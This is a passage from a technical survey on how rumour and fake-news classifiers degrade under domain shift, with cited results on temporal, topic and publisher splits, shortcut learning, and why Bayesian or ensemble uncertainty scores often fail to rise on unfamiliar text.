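A random sample of the pool gives a fair estimate of a classifier's accuracy on that pool, but next month's posts may differ. Kochkina and Liakata note that each new rumour can count as a new domain, so a rumour classifier may normally face domain shift. Domain shift can change the texts, the share that are false, or the correct label for a given text.

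### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its class, with one probability distribution for the training data and another for the data in use. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs only:

$$P_{\text{use}}(x) \neq P_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

A new event or platform brings new names, words and posting habits. *Embracing Domain Differences in Fake News* (Silva, Luo and colleagues, 2021) compared the political articles in PolitiFact with the entertainment articles in GossipCop. The two sets had different common words, and tweets about them spread at different speeds and to different depths. Many of the features a classifier learned from one set would be missing from the other.

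Label shift is a change in the share of each class, while the texts within a class stay the same:

$$P_{\text{use}}(y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y), \qquad P_{\text{use}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y)$$

About half of ISOT's articles are fake, but fakes would be much rarer in an ordinary news feed. If a classifier catches a share $r$ of the fakes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the genuine articles, and a share $\pi$ of all articles are fake, its precision is

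$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With recall $r = 0.95$ and false positive rate $f = 0.05$, precision is 0.95 when half of the articles are fake and 0.16 when 1% are. The classifier separates the two classes equally well in both cases, but in the second, most of the articles it flags are real.

Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same text:

$$P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

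A tweet announcing the supposed Prince concert in Toronto was an unverified rumour at first and a false one once no concert took place. The correct source-level label can also change when a website changes owners.

Datasets with different labelling schemes can produce a similar effect. Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *True or False*, trained BERT-based models on five rumour datasets and found that they did poorly on the other datasets' test sets. But Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*, object that the PHEME labels in that experiment separated rumours from non-rumours, while the Twitter 15 and Twitter 16 labels separated true from false. Some of the drop in performance therefore came from testing the models on a different task.

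### Rumours from new events and later dates

Most rumour experiments split their data at random, so the training and test sets cover the same stories. Kochkina and colleagues report that on PHEME, the performance gap between random splits and splits that hold out a whole event can reach about 38%.

In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) tested how splitting data by date affects BERT's ability to separate rumours from other posts. They trained it on the earliest 70% of each class and tested it on the latest 20%, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

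| Dataset | Random split | Split by date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter 15 | 87.9 | 52.8 |
| Twitter 16 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 75.7 |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 |

The classes in Twitter 15 and Twitter 16 are balanced here, so BERT's scores on their later posts were little better than guessing. Those test sets had only 149 and 80 posts. On PHEME, holding out whole events gave a score of 70.7, slightly worse than splitting by date.

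Mu and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to overlapping topics, including near-copies of the same post. In Twitter 15, 23% of the test posts in the random split differed from a training post by no more than two or three words, compared with 2% in the split by date. But these near-copies explain little of the gap in scores between the two splits. In the random split, BERT correctly classified all 35 near-copies and 102 of the other 114 posts (89%), compared with only 57% of posts in the split by date. Posts that are less alike but cover the same stories probably account for most of the gap.

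Moving to another dataset was harder still, even when both datasets came from the same years. Kochkina and colleagues trained five models to sort conversations into true, false, unverified and non-rumour. When trained on Twitter 15, BERT had an accuracy of 0.867 on held-out parts of that dataset and 0.152 on PHEME. The branch-LSTM was the weakest of the five on Twitter 15, at 0.591, but the best on PHEME, at 0.251, so held-out accuracy on Twitter 15 was a poor guide to which model to use on PHEME. Models trained on PHEME lost less accuracy when they moved to Twitter 15 (BERT went from 0.628 to 0.377), but their accuracy on PHEME is misleadingly high because 63% of its conversations are non-rumours.

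The same team then tested models on Twitter conversations about COVID-19 rumours, which appeared years after the training data. Only one of 42 combinations of model and training data beat the 39.8% accuracy of calling every rumour true. Part of the failure came from a change in the classes, because the models could also answer "unverified" or "non-rumour", but no conversation in the new set had either label.

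Kochkina and colleagues point out that nobody can separate time from topic for rumours, because later rumours always concern something new. They also used KL divergence to measure how much the vocabulary of each test set differed from that of its training set, and found that this distance had a correlation of −0.76 with accuracy. Much of this correlation comes from the contrast between testing within a dataset and across datasets. Among the eight training and test pairs in which the model had seen no examples from the test dataset, the correlation is about −0.5, so vocabulary distance is only a rough predictor of accuracy.

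There is less evidence on differences between platforms. Kochkina and colleagues used only Twitter data, and Mu and colleagues trained and tested on Weibo separately. Neither experiment tested a classifier on a different social network from the one it was trained on.

### News articles and their publishers

For news articles, the publisher seems to matter more than the date. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. They labelled each article reliable or unreliable by its publisher's rating on Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site. They trained a classifier on DeBERTa features and held out one kind of article at a time.

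The table uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Changes in class proportions distort it less than they distort F1.

| Held out from training | Score on familiar articles | Score on held-out articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
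| Least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Other questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The pandemic did not lower the classifiers' scores, probably because established publishers wrote about it much as they wrote about other topics. Performance also dropped unevenly across years. Classifiers trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 when tested on the other two years, while those trained on any year after 2017 scored 0.26 to 0.34 on 2017. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the scores correlated closely with the overlap in publishers between years.

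Variety among publishers partly protected the classifier. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the largest publisher for each type of source, the performance gap between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5, although the training set still held hundreds of thousands of articles. ISOT is close to this extreme because all its real articles come from one publisher.

These labels describe publishers rather than individual articles. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from across the publisher types and judged only 30 not credible, 26 of which came from questionable or conspiracy sources. The losses are therefore best read as a reduced ability to recognise unreliable publishers.

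Reasoning models from 2025 did better than the trained classifier on a sample of 28,000 articles. DeepSeek's model scored 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.46, while the classifier scored 0.41. But the models' written reasoning often referred to the reputations of the people and publishers quoted, and the stories may have been in their training data, so the comparison does not show how well they would do on unfamiliar news.

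Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, measured how much worse models designed to work across topics perform on a topic missing from their training data. They used political, entertainment and COVID-19 news, and trained each model with and without examples from the test topic. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, which is the chance that a fake item gets a higher "fake" score than a real one.

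| Model | Politics: with, without | Entertainment: with, without | COVID-19: with, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAUD (their own) | 98.2, 79.2 | 95.2, 75.4 | 96.2, 74.1 |
| MMHT | 97.7, 78.1 | 93.2, 73.1 | 95.3, 70.2 |
| M3FEND | 93.7, 65.4 | 90.5, 64.4 | 91.9, 66.8 |
| EANN | 66.8, 53.7 | 70.8, 60.9 | 68.2, 56.8 |

DAUD uses a large language model to summarise the news and describe the users who shared it, but it still lost about 20 points on a new topic. It led MMHT, the second-best model, by one to four points, so the choice between them mattered far less than whether the training data covered the topic. DAUD also relies on users who share news on several topics, and a new platform might have no such users.

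### The same corpus split by date and by subject

Verma's September 2026 audit of ISOT compares the effects of time and topic more cleanly because it splits a single corpus in different ways. Before splitting, Verma removed the subject field, the news agency's name and all exact duplicates. In the split by subject, models were trained on Reuters's US political news and several categories of fake news, then tested on Reuters's world news and the remaining fake categories. The table gives results for the best linear model. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and share of fakes.

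| Test set | Share fake | Average precision | Precision | Recall | Genuine articles flagged as fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 46.1% | 0.9995 | 0.993 | 0.988 | 0.6% |
| Later articles | 11.3% | 0.9964 | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.4% |
| New subjects | 11.9% | 0.9475 | 0.701 | 0.950 | 5.5% |

Average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fake articles above genuine ones across all thresholds, hardly changed for later articles. The articles on both sides of the date split come from the same news agency and the same kinds of website, mostly from 2016 and 2017, and the house styles of these sources changed little over that time.

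On new subjects, the model still largely ranked fake articles above genuine ones, but the fixed threshold became unusable because three in ten flagged articles were genuine. The model had probably learned to associate the vocabulary of US political reporting with genuine news. World news has less of that vocabulary, so its scores would move towards "fake". Suppose genuine articles used to score about −3 and fakes about 3, with the threshold at 0. If genuine articles on a new subject score 0.5 and fakes score 4, the ranking is still perfect, but the classifier flags everything.

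Verma attributes most of the fall in F1, from 0.991 to 0.807, to the lower share of fakes and the badly placed threshold. The lower share cannot have done it alone, because the test on later articles had almost the same share and its F1 was 0.977. With the error rates from the random split and 11.9% fakes, F1 would be about 0.97. With the error rates from the new subjects and the original 46.1% fakes, it would be about 0.94. The large fall needs both changes together, because a tenfold rise in false alarms does more harm when genuine articles outnumber fakes by seven to one. (Average precision also falls when fakes become rarer, but the test on later articles suggests that this effect was small here.)

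A DistilBERT classifier did better on the random split, with an F1 of 0.999, and far worse on new subjects. Its precision there was 0.149, which means it flagged about 77% of the genuine articles. It still ranked articles fairly well, with an average precision of 0.871, and the best possible threshold would have raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.80. Its developer would not have seen the problem in the usual checks, because its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects. Five training runs with different random seeds gave the same pattern.

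The split by subject also changes the type of website and the time of collection, as Verma acknowledges, so topic may not be the only cause. LIAR's short political statements differ from ISOT articles in almost every way. On LIAR, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than a classifier that always answers "real" (56.4%). The average LIAR statement has 18 words and the average ISOT article has 415, so length and format may explain part of that failure.

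### Shortcuts

The ISOT classifiers probably relied on house style. The words that counted most towards "real" were newswire conventions such as "said", weekday names and "factbox", while those that counted most towards "fake" were web-publishing conventions such as "video", "featured image", "getty images" and "watch".

Deleting the most influential words does not stop a classifier from learning a publisher's style, because the style is spread over the whole text. When Verma removed the 1,000 most influential words from the vocabulary, F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. With the full vocabulary, 543 training articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933. DistilBERT's larger performance drops on new subjects are consistent with this explanation, since a more capable model can learn the publisher's style more exactly.

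Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested directly for shortcuts, with seven detectors and 16 datasets. In their first experiment, they looked for shortcuts already present in the data. They labelled each item by sentiment, style, topic or perplexity (how predictable its wording is to a language model), then chose items so that the feature went with one class in training and the other in testing. For example, most misinformation might be negative in tone in the training set and positive in the test set. For comparison, they trained the same detector on a random sample of equal size. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy (%) with the random sample, then with the reversed pairing.

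| Dataset | Sentiment | Style | Topic | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHEME | 89.7, 31.0 | 85.4, 70.7 | 79.7, 64.1 | 82.5, 42.1 |
| Twitter 15 | 85.0, 35.0 | 90.6, 62.5 | 73.9, 47.8 | 80.8, 30.8 |
| Twitter 16 | 75.0, 25.0 | 88.2, 41.2 | 78.9, 52.6 | 64.7, 41.2 |
| PolitiFact | 90.0, 85.0 | 92.9, 85.7 | 100.0, 94.3 | 97.1, 77.1 |
| GossipCop | 47.6, 57.1 | 82.5, 70.0 | 88.2, 85.3 | 79.1, 25.6 |

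Performance fell most on the rumour datasets and least on PolitiFact. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only a few dozen items, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In their second experiment, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, rewrite the texts to add a feature. They again reversed which class the feature was paired with between training and testing. Human checkers found that the rewriting rarely changed whether a text was true. The table gives average accuracy over all 16 datasets, in per cent.

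| Feature added | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama 3, without training on the datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.1 | 80.2 | 58.8 |
| General rewriting | 17.3 | 11.2 | 54.8 |
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 19.2 | 52.6 |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8 | 6.7 | 56.4 |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0 | 6.4 | 56.9 |
| Simulated age of the author | 73.4 | 74.6 | 53.8 |

An accuracy of 7% with two classes is much worse than guessing, because the detector had learned the word choice almost perfectly and associated it with the wrong class. Three detectors designed to resist such biases also fell to between 7% and 23% when the added feature was easy to detect. Simulated age did little harm, probably because Llama 3 could not imitate an author's age convincingly. Wan and colleagues also found that training detectors on the sentiment-altered texts raised their accuracy on an ordinary sentiment test by up to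 26.7%.

Reversing the pairing completely is a worst case, so these figures do not estimate how the detectors would perform on a new event. Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 held up because it draws on the meaning of a text. A simpler explanation is that it was not trained on the altered data, so it could not learn the false pairing, and that it was not much better than guessing to begin with. Among the trained detectors, confidence rose as accuracy fell, so sending only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss many of their errors.

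## Why the uncertainty score can stay low on unfamiliar text

In shortcut tests by Wan and colleagues, the detectors' confidence rose as their accuracy fell. Bayesian averaging should prevent this. Training data constrain some of a network's weights tightly and others barely at all. The loosely constrained weights hardly matter on familiar posts, so all the plausible networks make similar predictions. Those weights do matter on an unfamiliar post, so the predictions should differ and mutual information should rise.

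A classifier that adds up one weight per word is a best case for Bayesian uncertainty on unfamiliar text. Suppose the familiar words in a post give a raw score of 3 for "false", and the post also contains ten words that never occurred in training. The training data carry no information about those ten weights, so the exact posterior leaves each at its prior, say a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Together they add 10 to the variance of the score. By the probit formula for the last-layer Laplace approximation, the probability of "false" falls from 0.95 to 0.79.

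D'Angelo and Henning (2021) explain in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar text assumes the plausible networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this disagreement, and a real classifier can lose it in several ways.

### When every member learns the same shortcut

Suppose every true article in a training set carries a news agency's tag and no fake article does. Five networks with different random starting weights all learn this rule because it is the easiest one that fits the data. Each gives a raw score for "fake" of about −3.9 if the tag is present and 3.9 if it is absent.

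A local newspaper then publishes a true article without a tag. The five networks give it probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 of being fake. The average is 0.98, so the predictive entropy is 0.141 bits. The expected entropy is 0.140 bits, which leaves a mutual information of about 0.0015 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. With the costs in the earlier deferral example, the system automatically flags anything above 0.96, so no reviewer would see the article. Using fifty networks instead of five would not help if they had all learned the same rule.

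If the fifth network had instead learned to judge by subject matter and gave the article a 0.10 probability of being fake, the average probability would be 0.80. The mutual information would be 0.50 bits, high enough to send the article to a reviewer.

Shortcuts can also raise disagreement. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, sorted handwritten digits into three groups (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and coloured images by group, so that a network could ignore the digit. They trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on images of 0, which was in none of the groups. When at least 95% of the training images had the colour cue, the networks in an ensemble were confident about most test images but chose different groups, and mutual information was close to its maximum.

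The contrast probably arises because the zeros had none of the colours, so each network put them in a group more or less by accident. An article without a tag looks just like the fake articles in the training set, so the missing tag pushes every network towards labelling it fake. Wimmer and colleagues accept that no conflict appears if all members learn the same shortcut. In one of their tests, where the cue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the members began to agree again as training went on.

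Shared errors also make disagreement less useful for choosing cases to review. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) models ensembles whose members share part of their error. In its simulations, when reviewers could check only a fixed number of cases, ranking them by disagreement alone caught fewer mistakes than ranking them by entropy. The model is idealised, with normally distributed noise, and the simulations did not use real classifiers.

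### When unfamiliar text gets familiar features

Last-layer Laplace puts its distribution over the final layer only, and a team might also train several output layers on one frozen language model to save computing time. Both methods work on the feature vector $z(x)$ that the encoder, the earlier part of the network, computes from the text. If the encoder gives a new hoax the same features as an old agency report, the output layer has to treat them alike:

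$$z(x_{\text{new}}) = z(x_{\text{old}}) \;\Rightarrow\; p(y \mid x_{\text{new}}, \mathcal{D}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{old}}, \mathcal{D})$$

When the encoder gives a hoax the same features as a familiar agency report, the variance is also the same, so the hoax gets the report's low uncertainty. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call this feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They studied networks with a Gaussian process on top of the encoder. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples' features, so it should detect unfamiliar inputs well, but in practice it often did not.

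They traced the problem to the training objective, which has a term for fitting the data and a penalty for complexity. Near the end of training the first term settles at a constant, and only the penalty can still improve:

$$\log \big| K + \sigma^2 I \big|$$

Here $K$ holds the similarity between the features of every pair of training examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. For two examples with similarity $k$, ignoring the noise, the determinant is $1 - k^2$. It is 0.75 when $k$ is 0.5 and 0.19 when $k$ is 0.9, so moving examples closer together lowers the penalty. An encoder trained to do this can also place unfamiliar inputs very close to the training data. Training an ordinary classifier has a weaker form of the same effect, because preserving differences that don't help separate the classes doesn't lower its loss.

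The remedy is to make the encoder roughly preserve distances:

$$L_1 \, \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|z(x) - z(x')\| \;\le\; L_2 \, \|x - x'\|$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper one stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps. van Amersfoort and colleagues enforce both limits with connections that carry each layer's input past the layer, and with a cap on how much each layer can stretch its input. They tested whether a model trained on photographs of objects would give house numbers a higher uncertainty. For one type of model, AUROC was 0.498 without the limits, no better than chance, and 0.959 with them. For another, it rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The models with the limits also had a different network design, so the limits may not account for all of the improvement. The model with an AUROC of 0.498 still classified 93.6% of the object photographs correctly, so high accuracy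 on familiar data does not rule out collapse.

Preserving distances would probably help less with text. A hoax about a new disease contains new words, so it might stay apart from the training posts. But if somebody negates one verb in a true report, the result is still close to the original by any ordinary measure of distance, and an encoder that preserved distances would keep the two together.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training does not require a classifier to learn the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained one on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. For text, they used BART, a pre-trained language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.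 A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 90% of the pairs from two other datasets.

This evidence counts less against deferral than it seems to, because deferral is meant to send reviewers the classifier's errors, whether or not the text comes from a new source. One of the two datasets, SNLI, uses the same three classes as the training data, so BART may have been both confident and correct on many of its pairs.

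### When the approximation is too narrow

An approximate posterior can leave out uncertainty that the exact one would contain. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved this for uncertainty between clusters of training data in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their theorems cover the variance of the raw output $f(x)$, before any softmax, in fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

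The first theorem applies when every weight has its own independent normal distribution, as in the usual form of variational inference. Take a point $r$ on the straight line between two inputs $p$ and $q$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

if either of two conditions holds. The line passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than $p$ and $q$ are. Or the line crosses, at a right angle, the plane on which one input coordinate is zero, and $r$ is closer to that plane than $p$ and $q$ are.

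The second theorem covers MC dropout that leaves the inputs intact. There the variance is a convex function of the input, so on any line it is never higher than at the worse of the two ends. The proof is short. Let $a_i(x)$ be the input to hidden unit $i$ and $w_i$ its output weight. Since the first layer's weights are fixed and dropout switches units off independently,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\, \max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

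where $b$ is a constant added to the output. Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, which is a convex shape, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

Suppose the variance is 0.01 at two clusters of training posts, one political and one about entertainment, and a new post lies halfway between them. Dropout can give the new post a variance of at most 0.01. Independent normal weights allow at most 0.02 if one of the conditions holds. In Foong and colleagues' test with two clusters, the near-exact posterior had clearly higher uncertainty in the gap than at the data, while both approximations had no more uncertainty there than at the data.

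The limit does not apply to deeper networks, because Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous pattern of averages and variances. But training did not find the right pattern. The standard deviation between the clusters was often about a tenth of what it should have been, and adding layers did not help. Even when variational training started from weights that already gave the right uncertainty, that uncertainty was lost during training.

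The missing uncertainty can make active learning worse than random selection. Foong and colleagues had each method choose 50 examples to label from 11,934 ship-engine records, each with 14 measurements. The table gives the prediction error after labelling. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer: chosen by uncertainty | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: chosen by uncertainty | Four hidden layers: random |
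| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Variational inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, variational inference never chose examples from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, which lie between the others. MC dropout kept choosing examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall as labels were added.

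*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) responds that the first theorem weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, the theorem already allows the variance in the middle to be 1,024 times the average variance at the surrounding points. The paper also shows a network with three hidden layers that does become uncertain between clusters. Since BERT's feature vector has 768 numbers, the theorem hardly restricts a classifier built on it. The theorem matters more for a small network that combines a few signals, such as the age of an account and the share of replies that deny a rumour.

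Deep ensembles have a different weakness. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* works out their disagreement exactly for a linear model with more weights than training examples. Without weight decay, training changes the weights only along directions that occur in the data and leaves the rest at their random starting values. If those values have a standard deviation of $\alpha$, the variance across members for an input $x$ is

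$$\alpha^2 \, \| P x \|^2$$

where $P x$ is the part of $x$ that lies outside the training data. For the post with ten new words, $\|Px\|^2$ is 10. Starting values with a standard deviation of 1 give a variance of 10 and a probability of 0.79, the same as the exact posterior. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 0.1 and the probability stays at 0.95. A setting that developers usually choose to make training stable thus decides how uncertain the ensemble is about new words. Weight decay shrinks the unused weights towards zero, and then the ensemble ignores the new words entirely.

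*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes that large networks may also show less disagreement because each behaves like an average of many smaller models, and such averages resemble each other. If the smaller models' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 100 independent ones have a standard deviation of 0.02. The paper demonstrates the effect with random forests, whose disagreement shrinks as each forest gets more trees.

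### When exact inference is not enough

Better approximation cannot solve every problem, because the exact posterior also has faults. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) started from the situation in the ten-word example. If an input is zero in every training example, the weights that multiply it have no effect on the likelihood. If the prior also treats those weights as independent of the rest, their posterior equals their prior. When the input is no longer zero, the network multiplies it by a random weight drawn from the prior.

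The argument also covers inputs that vary but always satisfy some linear relation. Let $x^j$ be the $j$-th input, and suppose that in every training example

$$\sum_j c_j x^j = c_0$$

for fixed numbers $c_j$ and $c_0$. The same combination of the first layer's weights and bias then keeps its prior distribution. The averaged prediction depends on how far a new input departs from the relation. Ordinary training with weight decay sets that combination to zero, so a single network ignores the departure.

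The effect on accuracy can be large. A nearly exact Bayesian network was more than five points more accurate than a single ordinary network on clean photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%. A linear classifier avoids this because random weights with an average of zero don't change its predicted label. But ReLU units set negative values to zero, so the disturbances no longer cancel out. A weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 contributes 0.4 on average after a ReLU unit, not 0.

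For deferral, this failure has a useful side. The random weights that spoil the prediction also make the sampled networks disagree, which should send the post to a reviewer. Dropout networks and ensembles behave more like the single network, as Izmailov and colleagues explain, so they keep more of their accuracy but give less warning. The prior that they propose as a remedy has the same drawback. It gives the first layer's weights the covariance

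$$\alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Weights for directions that hardly vary in training then stay near zero. This improved accuracy on most kinds of altered images, though not all, but it must also reduce disagreement about inputs that depart from the training data in exactly those directions.

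D'Angelo and Henning question whether a posterior should detect unfamiliar inputs. In their thought experiment, a model family has only two members, which give different answers on every input. Once the training data rule out one of them, applying Bayes' rule correctly gives an uncertainty score of zero on every input, including unfamiliar ones.

A real network has far more candidates, so what happens away from the data depends on the prior. D'Angelo and Henning compared Gaussian processes, for which exact inference is possible. The variance at a new input $x_*$ is

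$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs and the $\beta_i$ depend on the training data. If $k$ falls with distance, as in $e^{-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2l^2}$ with a length scale $l$, the first term is always 1 and the second fades away from the training examples. With one noise-free example, the variance is 0.63 at a distance of $l$ and almost 1 at $3l$. But the similarity that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network does not behave like a distance, and its first term changes from place to place. High uncertainty away from the data is then no longer assured, even with exact inference.

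Good predictions can require low uncertainty on new inputs. On data from a repeating pattern, a model with a prior that assumed repetition had about half the test error of one with a distance-based prior (0.014 against 0.029). Its uncertainty also stayed low far outside the data, because the prior assumed that the pattern would continue. Pre-training a language model probably has a similar effect, because it gives the classifier strong assumptions about words that do not appear in the labelled posts. These assumptions improve predictions when they are correct, but they also keep uncertainty low when they lead to errors.

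More labelled data can make the uncertainty score worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary network. In the text example, if ten times as many posts reduced the variance of a score from 10 to 1, the probability would rise from 0.79 to 0.93, even though the model might have learned nothing more about the new topic.

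### When the correct label changes

All the scores discussed so far depend on the text $x$ and the training data $\mathcal{D}$, which don't change when the facts do. A classifier might correctly give the tweet about the Prince concert in Toronto a 0.95 probability of "unverified". After the correct label changes to "false", it still gives the tweet the same probabilities and, apart from the randomness of dropout, the same uncertainty. On a thousand such posts, its accuracy could fall from 95% to almost zero while their average entropy stayed at 0.3 bits or a little more.

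A model that also takes replies as input gets new information once people start to deny the story. But the predictions in Kochkina and Liakata's study seldom changed as replies arrived, so a classifier with access to replies may not make much use of them.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar problem in robotics. They trained three networks to predict how a block would move when a robot pushed it, all using features from one frozen image encoder. When they made the floor slippery, the prediction error grew 2.8 times while disagreement among the networks fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which does not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The features contained evidence of the slippery floor, but the networks did not use the block's responses to earlier pushes. Khan and Šiljak do not expect a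 more varied ensemble to help, because its members would miss the same information.

Reducing uncertainty about a new domain requires labels from that domain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives an example in which the labels in a new region depend on a fact that has no effect on the labels in the old one. No number of old examples reduces the 1 bit of uncertainty about the new region, but a single new label removes it. If one new label in ten is wrong, ten new labels still bring the uncertainty below 0.01 bits on average. The labels of real posts do not depend on a single fact, so a team would need more labels than in this example.

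### What the Bayesian methods can guarantee

The clearest result in favour of Bayesian scores is the proof by Kristiadi and colleagues that a normal distribution over the weights limits a ReLU network's confidence far from its training data. Far enough out, the network is a linear function, so if a developer multiplies an input by a growing factor $\delta$, the raw score grows in proportion. With a distribution over the weights, the mean of the score, $m$, still grows with $\delta$, but its variance $v$ grows with $\delta^2$. For two classes, the probit formula then gives

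$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\delta m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi \delta^2 v / 8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\pi v / 8}}\right)$$

The limit is below 1, but it need not be low. The table shows the confidence for $m = 3$.

| Variance of the score | $\delta = 1$ | $\delta = 10$ | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary network) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
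| 10 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues show that it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so a developer has to compromise. Their proof covers classifiers with two classes, though their experiments with more classes gave similar results. A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), addresses the overconfidence that remains as inputs move arbitrarily far from the training data.

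The theorem describes an extreme case that text may never reach. A post can't be multiplied by ten, and BERT uses a smoother variant of ReLU and rescales its internal values at every layer. A hoax on a new topic is more likely to combine features of ordinary size in an unusual way.

Another option is to use a different kind of model. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities to inputs unlike the training data, while a Gaussian process and another Bayesian model without a fixed number of parameters stayed near 0.5. D'Angelo and Henning showed, on problems with only a few inputs, that some networks can imitate the distance-based Gaussian process, for instance by using cosine units instead of ReLU. Other methods build the desired behaviour into the prior, but someone has to specify in advance the range of inputs where it should hold, which is hard to do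 for new topics.

Bayesian scores are most likely to help when labels are scarce, because the posterior is still wide. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that, after training on small datasets, Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary scores did. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the advantage fades as data accumulate. A newsroom with a few hundred labelled posts about a breaking story is in a similar position, but it would still need an encoder that separates the new posts from the old ones.

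## Measured quality of uncertainty scores under domain shift

An approximate Bayesian score may rise on unfamiliar text or stay low, depending on the encoder, the prior and the approximation, so a team has to measure what its own classifier does. The usual test is to train a classifier on one kind of data, compute its uncertainty on familiar and shifted examples, and check how well the scores match the errors in each group. Most published tests use images, some use text, and few use misinformation.

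### Distorted photographs and scrambled advertisements

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty scores under domain shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, variational inference, and last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference. For images, they distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. For models that predict clicks on online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of each record's categories with random new ones.

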